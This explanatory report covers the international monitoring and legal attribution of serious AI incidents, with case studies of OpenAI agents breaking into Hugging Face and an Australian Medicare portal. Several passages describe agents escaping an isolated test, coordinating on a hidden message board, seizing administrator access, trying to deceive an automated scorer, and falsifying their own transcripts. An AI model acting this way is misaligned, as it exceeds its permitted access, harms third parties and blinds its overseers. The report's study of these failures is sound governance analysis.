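# International Monitoring and Attribution of Serious AI Incidents

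## What counts as a serious AI incident, and what it means to attribute one

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or contributes to, death, severe injury, the disruption of critical infrastructure or similarly serious harm. Some incidents cross borders, as when the people hurt live in one country and the company that built the system, or the person who used it, is in another. International monitoring means detecting such events and telling the states they affect. Attribution means establishing where the harmful conduct came from, why it happened and who must answer for it. States have done both for decades with reactor accidents, air crashes and chemical weapons. They have barely begun to do so for AI, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from industrial safety and the law of cyber operations.

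Suppose that technicians at a regional hospital discover that someone or something has broken into the network, copied patient records and shut down the server that assigns beds. Ambulances go elsewhere for a night, and a patient dies on the longer journey. The commands came from a rented server abroad, at a pace that suggests software rather than a person typing. The government has at least four explanations to consider. A foreign intelligence service may have attacked the hospital. A criminal may have stolen the records to sell them. A company testing an AI system may have let the test spill onto the open internet. Or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction, may have entered the hospital's network while doing another task, without anyone ordering it to. On the first night, all four can leave the same traces on the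 hospital's machines, but a diplomatic protest would make sense only if a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, which drafted them after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or a more severe form of these harms. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity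 to cope.

Under the OECD's definition, disruption of infrastructure counts as serious only if it is also irreversible, so the failure of a hospital bed server that technicians restore by morning may not qualify. The death does qualify, even though it resulted from an ambulance being diverted, because the definition covers indirect harm.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent that reaches the controls of a hospital's infusion pumps without changing them has produced a near miss. A hospital that gives an agent access to pumps it has no need to touch has created a hazard even if nothing happens. The same event can be both a near miss and an incident. If an agent reaches the pumps and leaves them alone but copies patient records,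 it has narrowly missed causing a serious incident and has already caused an ordinary one by breaching patients' rights.

A statutory definition determines who must report an incident and who may be liable, so legislators have a reason to define incidents more narrowly than the maintainers of a research database would. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws also differ on timing, with the European Union's AI Act focusing mainly on harm that has occurred and California's law also covering some conduct that only raises the risk of catastrophe. The OECD deliberately left the threshold of seriousness open so that each jurisdiction could set its own.

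The OECD definition covers both deliberate misuse and malfunction, regardless of fault. All four explanations of the hospital intrusion could therefore describe an AI incident, provided that an AI system was involved, which someone has to establish. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) list AI involvement first among eight criteria for deciding when an event needs an international response, and attach a level of confidence to the answer.

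Incidents are also hard to count. If the same agent entered forty hospitals in twelve countries, officials could record one incident or forty, and Sidhu and colleagues list this choice as an open problem. The choice affects whether anyone raises the alarm. Gomez and colleagues discuss a wave of non-consensual sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. They argue that the pattern was severe even where a single image would score only moderately, but their own scale, which rates each category of harm separately, captured that severity poorly.

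### Detection, notification, investigation and attribution

Four tasks come before any judgment on an intrusion: noticing it, telling those who need to know, finding out what happened, and naming who was behind it. A government may do one of these well and be unable to do another.

Detecting AI incidents requires records of what a system did, software that flags odd entries, and people who review the flags. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hospital staff see a dead server, the cloud company can see a customer's machine sending unusual traffic, and the model's developer can see an account whose agent is issuing network commands, but none of them sees the whole event. Aviation and other mature industries routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted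 equivalent for AI.

Notification needs a duty to report, because the party that knows most about an incident may have commercial reasons to stay quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, divides the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. They are the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which incidents count, how far the risk must have materialised, how the authority enforces reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

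It is hard to set how far a risk must have materialised before it counts as an incident, because the signals are scattered among different parties. Gomez and colleagues found that most reporting triggers in the European and Californian laws depend on confirmed harm. But a developer may see its model do something dangerous and never learn of the resulting harm, because it happens on other people's systems. They propose that developers report without confirmed harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. Under this wider duty, the receiving authority would have to read more reports, many of them about minor events.

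An investigation needs access to people, places and documents. The United Nations human rights office's handbook, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights and Humanitarian Law* (2015), describes how missions proceed when a government refuses access. UN missions on Syria in 2011 and Gaza in 2009 met witnesses in neighbouring countries, invited others to testify abroad and relied more on official statements and public material, and they still reached conclusions. But this approach depends on witnesses who can travel, and there may have been no human witness to what happened during an AI agent's session.

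Attributing an incident requires a mandate to judge. In cyber affairs, states claim that authority for themselves. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects their legal positions. In that collection, Canada holds that a state has no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution, and Estonia describes attribution as a national political decision that rests on technical and legal considerations. An international inquiry has only the authority its founders give it, so the United Nations handbook tells commissions to write down their mandate, including whose conduct they may examine, before they begin. The developer's engineers may have complete access without such a mandate, while the victim's foreign ministry may have the mandate but lack access.

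### Technical, causal and legal attribution

Lawyers and diplomats developed most of the theory of attribution to deal with hacking by humans. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person pressing the keys and to the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), by a joint group of Chinese and European lawyers, divides attribution into technical, political and legal. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, uses much the same division in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023).

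Political attribution means publicly naming a culprit. It may rest on intelligence or on a judgment about who stands to gain. Chen and colleagues stress that it cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a state takes in response to a wrong done to it.

When the attacker is a human hacker, investigators rarely need to ask separately why the machine acted as it did, because a person entered the commands. An AI agent may act hours after its last instruction, so why it acted becomes a separate question. This inquiry can reasonably be called causal attribution, and the hospital example shows how it falls between the technical and legal inquiries.

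Technical attribution establishes which model, account, machine and operator an action came from. For example, investigators might trace the commands to the rented server and then, with the developer's help, to an agent that ran on a particular model under a small security firm's account. For the best-equipped governments, this is often the easier part of attribution. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* argues that in cyber operations generally, the most advanced states can identify the machines without much difficulty, but the people, organisations or states legally responsible remain hard to identify.

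Several things could explain why the firm's account was involved. An employee may have ordered the break-in, or a thief may have used the firm's password. The firm may have asked the agent to test a client's defences and typed the wrong range of addresses, or it may have set correct limits that the agent exceeded. Investigators could establish the cause from the text of the instructions, the permissions the firm granted and the record of the session, but not from the hospital's own machines.

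An AI incident can have more than one cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is the link between the AI system and the event, for which the reporter can select several answers, including direct cause, contributing factor, human error and intentional misuse. These answers are the reporter's opinion, and an investigator would have to test them.

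Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a particular state or person under a rule of law. Even if the investigators were confident that the firm set proper limits and the agent exceeded them, they would still not know who is legally responsible for the death. EU Cyber Direct's *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* contrasts law enforcement, which looks for a responsible individual or entity, with international law, which settles the rights and obligations of states. A prosecutor may find nobody who intended the intrusion. To hold another state responsible, the hospital's government would have to connect the private firm to that state. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which warned that an operation's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. They add that automation can obscure the human agency on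 which state responsibility has traditionally rested.

Investigators can also establish who is legally responsible before they establish what caused the incident. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who disables another country's power grid from official infrastructure without authorisation. The state is still responsible for the act, under rules that hold states responsible for officials who exceed their orders. If such an officer had sent the commands to the hospital while acting in an official capacity, the victim's lawyers could make their case without knowing whether anyone had ordered the attack.

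### Standards of proof

Any of these findings can be more or less certain. A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before treating a claim as established, and it is normally higher when more is at stake.

Reasonable grounds is the lowest of the three standards of proof that international inquiries and courts most often discuss. The UN commission on North Korea treated this standard as met when it had reliable information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe an event had happened. Fact-finding bodies use the standard to report on abuses and to recommend that others investigate further.

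The balance of probabilities standard is met when a claim is more likely true than not. Civil courts in many countries use it to decide claims for compensation. The UN commission on Libya chose it in 2011 and said it was not seeking the evidence needed for a criminal conviction. The UN mission on Israel's interception of an aid flotilla in 2010 adopted the same standard but also wanted its members to feel sure of their conclusions, which seems stricter, so the name of a standard does not always show how strictly a panel applied it.

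Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, does not use that phrase, but Chen and colleagues note that it has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. They also describe an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, under which the claim must be highly probable.

The same evidence about the hospital incident could meet one standard of proof and fail another. The server's address and the pattern of commands might give reasonable grounds to open an inquiry and ask another government for help. The account records and the session log might show on the balance of probabilities that the firm's agent caused the incident, and support a claim for damages. To convict an employee, a prosecutor would have to rule out the possibility that someone else had stolen the password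 and used it.

There is no agreed standard of proof outside a courtroom. Chen and colleagues report that, on the prevailing view, a state needs stronger proof for a harsher response. Their own group split on what the law requires. The European members hold that international law sets no particular standard for a state acting alone, but that the state bears the legal risk of accusing the wrong party. The Chinese members hold that some threshold must apply, though they concede that nobody may be able to define it. On the European view, then, an accused state has no fixed test to hold its accuser to, while on the Chinese view it can reject an accusation as insufficiently proved without offering its own account of the incident.

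Chen and colleagues did agree that present law does not require a state to prove its innocence when an attack comes from its infrastructure. The victim must generally produce the evidence, including evidence that someone else holds. Some writers would shift the burden to the state whose infrastructure was used, arguing that it has better access to the facts.

### Who holds the evidence

That last difficulty is worse for AI than for most hazards. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage where it fell, and a chemical leaves traces in soil and blood. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the victim can see the effects, but much of the evidence that explains them is elsewhere, in logs, model weights and transcripts. Logs record who used a system, when, and which tools it called. Model weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and investigators may need them to test whether it would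 act the same way again. Transcripts record an agent's session step by step, including its instructions and often a running commentary that the model generated. Private companies hold most of this material, and the developer, the cloud provider and the customer who ran the agent may all be outside the hospital's country.

A transcript can be better evidence than anything a human hacker leaves behind, because it can record each step as the model takes it. Investigators still need to read it carefully, because a model's commentary on its actions does not prove what caused them. The transcript may also be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues report that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing and investigation well, and that companies running AI systems cannot always monitor what users feed into them. Storing more would help investigators, but it would also mean keeping more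 sensitive data about every other customer. Investigators who have the model's weights can try rerunning a session, but most models choose their output partly at random, so a harmless rerun does not show that the original session was harmless.

The company with the best records may also have a stake in the findings, because it may be the one at fault under two of the four explanations for the hospital intrusion, the accidental test and the agent acting without orders. To show that nobody altered the evidence, investigators would want a chain of custody, which records who held each piece and when, but for server logs that chain begins inside the company.

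A government that does not trust the company could try to collect the material itself. Chen and colleagues observe that states often covertly carry out digital forensics on foreign territory, which risks violating the other state's sovereignty. A tribunal might admit the results, but the collection would still be unlawful. International law also has no comprehensive rules on evidence for such disputes. Whether the hospital's government reads the transcript therefore depends largely on the law of the country where the company keeps it and on how willing the company is to hand it over.

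## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an investigation that depended on the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the agents to do this. OpenAI held the transcripts of the intrusion and chose to show many of them to outsiders, largely on its own terms.

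The harm was small compared with the death in the hospital example. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), reproduces an account in which the only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking skill. Under the OECD's definition this was probably an ordinary incident. It was also a near miss for something worse, because the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

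### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, when the company cut off the intruders' access. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which AI model had powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anyone can download.

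OpenAI's discovery has two dates because it happened in two steps. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research network, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They connected it with the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day. The technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August shows that the alert came six days after the intrusion ended, and that a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered it. The July announcement said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026), which could wrongly suggest that the team caught the intrusion as it happened.

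The sources also differ by a day on when the two companies first spoke. After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Simon Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's written report gives 17 July and is probably more reliable.

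OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on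 them.

The gap between an event and its disclosure varied widely, even within this one company:

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed first | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | May | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May | OpenAI, 5 August |
| Agents take administrator control of an internal OpenAI server | 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI's monitoring, with alerts on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI, 5 August |
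| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Agents take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring, 19 July | OpenAI, 5 August |

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion within a week of the first break-in. The May events inside OpenAI's network became public only after about ten weeks, when OpenAI was already explaining that intrusion. As part of the May events, agents found login tokens that users had accidentally exposed and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion.

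### How the two companies' records matched

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The company learned in detail what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, but not who was responsible.

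OpenAI supplied the missing information. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intruder took them, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

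OpenAI treated the credentials alone as evidence only that the two companies might be looking at the same incident. The account and the server name were much stronger evidence because each company had found them independently. This was technical attribution as defined earlier, since it tied the intrusion to particular machines and, through OpenAI's logs, to particular models and test runs. It also depended on some luck. As Willison points out, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it called about a routine precaution.

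If OpenAI had kept no logs, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, which might have led it to OpenAI's network. But it could not have established why the attack happened, because the evidence for that was in the agents' instructions and transcripts.

If OpenAI had kept the logs but denied involvement, Hugging Face would have had to rely on the police. American investigators can obtain a company's records through the courts if they have grounds, and the server name might have provided those grounds. But the evidence could have been destroyed before investigators obtained it. On 20 July OpenAI's staff were shutting down the message board and rebuilding compromised machines, as responders to any intrusion would, and they had to make a deliberate effort to preserve copies first. A company that wanted to hide its role could have done the same cleanup without keeping copies.

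Records from a developer abroad would have been even harder to obtain, because an American court order has little force in another country unless that country cooperates. Schneier predicts "an international crisis" if the model and the company had been Chinese, which seems plausible. The victim would have had the name of a foreign company's server and signs of a sophisticated automated attack. The innocent explanation, that a test had gone wrong, would have depended almost entirely on records the suspect controlled, and the victim's government would have had little reason to trust those records.

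### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key technical findings as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. For a more independent inquiry into the agents' behaviour, it brought in three investigators from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep those systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

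The investigators got all their records from OpenAI. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts and later some 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They also received a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. To find out how much the transcripts left out, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

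The company then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts. It used a simpler selection rule this time, including every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. With the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing mostly because some transcripts had gaps or ended early.

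About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

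OpenAI first wrote, in July, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. These agents had worked out the code that would prove success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

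For causal attribution, the transcripts show that nearly all the agents, and perhaps every one, began with ordinary test tasks whose instructions allowed only a specified method, so it is unlikely that an employee ordered the intrusion. The model's reasoning is weaker evidence of why the agents then broke the rules, because it is only the model's own commentary. The investigators did not examine the faulty containment that let the agents out.

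### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it or test whether it would behave the same way again. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. They also had to reconstruct when each action happened, because the transcripts did not include times for individual actions.

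The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false records of what an agent had done or what result it had received. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not exclude subtler ones. The copy of the message board may also have been altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster where the board ran, which probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought this unlikely to have happened, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. Both the company and the agents under investigation were therefore in a position to alter the records.

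Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes and sometimes accepted the intruding agents' view of their own conduct. One described an attempt to slip malicious code past Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

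### The case for invited investigators

Even before its own findings were out, METR argued that developers should open such incidents to independent inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation, including one into the training that produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner, and the Hugging Face inquiry was one of them. The parties agreed its terms nine days after OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion, and the findings appeared four weeks later. Few public agencies could have assembled people able to interpret the transcripts so quickly, let alone obtained the computing capacity that OpenAI lent the investigators.

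The objection is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what the investigators could examine. It fixed the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the May warnings and the attack on its own cluster. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for repair. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked a cut. They also admit that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

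To its credit, OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they complained, and this changed the findings. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. But a weakness of the arrangement was that access depended on OpenAI's consent. After the first visit, OpenAI could have ended the inquiry with a sample that covered less than a third of the activity, and the investigators could only have pointed this out. Air-accident investigators in many countries, by contrast, have legal powers to obtain evidence.

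The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why it let the tests continue after two alerts. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

### Inquiries by public authorities

Some critics wanted an inquiry that did not need OpenAI's consent. On 30 July, Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide how they disclose incidents and what outsiders learn, and called on Congress to investigate.

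Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter on 9 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he called it "reckless" to have continued testing after detecting rogue behaviour, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". He asked for internal records and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. His complaint about redactions does not necessarily contradict the investigators' assurance, which covered only what mattered to their seven questions. Hawley asked about the company's policies and its handling of the warnings.

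Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately demanded that OpenAI immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models' risks. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That week it also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

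Criminal liability is less clear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that when OpenAI came forward, nobody knew whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why prosecutors should not charge OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread much further than he expected. A court convicted Morris under the same Act. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test. A prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who intended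 the unauthorised access, and the published evidence does not point to anyone who did.

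## The Medicare portal breach and the responsibility of states

Both companies in the Hugging Face intrusion were American, so no government had reason to complain to another. Three weeks earlier, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody in Australia had noticed. On the known facts, the United States is probably not legally responsible to Australia for that breach, because international law holds states responsible mainly for their own conduct, and the agent belonged to a private company and acted without orders.

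### The breach and the notification

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs the site. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement.

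The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then ran commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and source code, retrieved credentials and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why published accounts differ by a day.

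OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and the government's documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a Services Australia inbox for members of the public to report security flaws.

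Staff at the agency opened the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia had classed the incident as low-impact and handled it as an ordinary security flaw. During those days the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would publish first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect it.

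### What the hearing and the review established

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have sent a warning with partial information, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents.

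OpenAI's account also changed. OpenAI told Services Australia in its September email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The government's first account of the other websites needed correcting too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the agents' contact with three other sites as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. OpenAI later disclosed that its model had obtained configuration data and operational logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. Services Australia checked the company's claims about the Medicare portal against its own server logs. But Australia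 depended on OpenAI to learn that there was anything to check, and only OpenAI could show what task the agent had been working on.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a rapid review with the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review confirmed OpenAI's account or relied on it.

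### The two elements of a wrongful act

The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the main rules on when one state must answer to another. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the UN General Assembly, drafted them over several decades. States never turned them into a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law.

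The Commission's commentary, in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, explains that the Articles contain "secondary rules": the general conditions under which a state is responsible, and the consequences that follow. States' obligations themselves come from treaties and other parts of customary law, not from the Articles.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its obligations. Australia would need to establish both attribution and breach. It would have to prove damage or bad intent only if the obligation in question requires it.

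Technical attribution was easy because OpenAI came forward. Legal attribution to the United States is a separate question, and the Articles provide several possible grounds for it.

Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as ministries, armies, courts and local authorities. OpenAI is none of these. The International Court of Justice has accepted that a group can count as an organ in practice if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. OpenAI does not fit that description, because it has private investors and millions of private customers.

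Article 5 covers people and bodies that exercise governmental authority under a state's law without being organs of the state. A private company that runs a prison is a typical example, and the state is responsible for what its guards do in that role. Researching public spending on skin medicines as a training exercise involves no governmental authority, and OpenAI did not claim to be acting for any government.

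Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. It is the usual basis for attributing the acts of rebels, militias and hackers to a state. Courts have disagreed about how much control the state must have.

### Effective control and overall control

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, even though the United States had financed, trained, equipped and helped to organise them, and had taken part in choosing their targets. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court held the United States responsible, however, for its own conduct, including arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan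 waters.

The Court applied the same test in the *Bosnia Genocide* case (2007), which concerned the massacre at Srebrenica. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army that carried it out. The judges asked whether Serbia had given instructions for, or exercised effective control over, each operation in which the killings occurred, and found that Bosnia had proved neither. But they found that Serbia had breached a separate duty to try to prevent genocide.

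Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had taken a looser approach in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes. They held that a state answers for an organised armed group if it has overall control, which means that it funds or equips the group and also helps plan its military activity in general. This test does not require proof that the state ordered each act. For individuals and loosely organised groups, however, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later public approval. The International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007, reasoning that it would make states answer for conduct too remote from their own decisions. The court accepted that the test might still be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, which was the question before the tribunal.

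The choice between the tests matters little for the Medicare breach, though it matters a great deal when a government finances hackers and lets them choose the targets. Effective control would require American officials to have directed the training run or the break-in, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has suggested that they did. Overall control applies to organised armed groups. Even if a court extended it to companies, it would require a government to help plan what the company does, which goes well beyond regulating the company or buying its products.

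The remaining basis for attribution is Article 11, under which a state becomes responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The United States has not publicly claimed the Medicare breach as its own conduct.

### How a contract, an order or an endorsement would change the answer

Suppose the American health department had hired OpenAI to collect foreign statistics on medical spending, and the agent had broken into the portal while doing so. The contract would not make OpenAI an organ of the state, and collecting statistics would probably not count as exercising governmental authority. The department would have instructed OpenAI, but only to do something lawful. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives private persons a lawful task does not generally assume the risk that they will carry it out unlawfully. The Commission suggested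 asking whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Australia could argue that the break-in was incidental because an agent told to find data will predictably look for ways around obstacles. The United States could reply that it had asked for published figures. The outcome would depend on the wording of the contract and on what officials knew about how the model tended to behave.

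The case would be easier to decide if a law had authorised the company to gather intelligence for the government. Article 5 would then probably apply, and under Article 7 the state would be responsible for the company's conduct even if the company had exceeded its authority or ignored its instructions. No equally broad rule covers contractors that fall only under Article 8, so if two companies with similar agents made similar mistakes, one government could be responsible and the other not.

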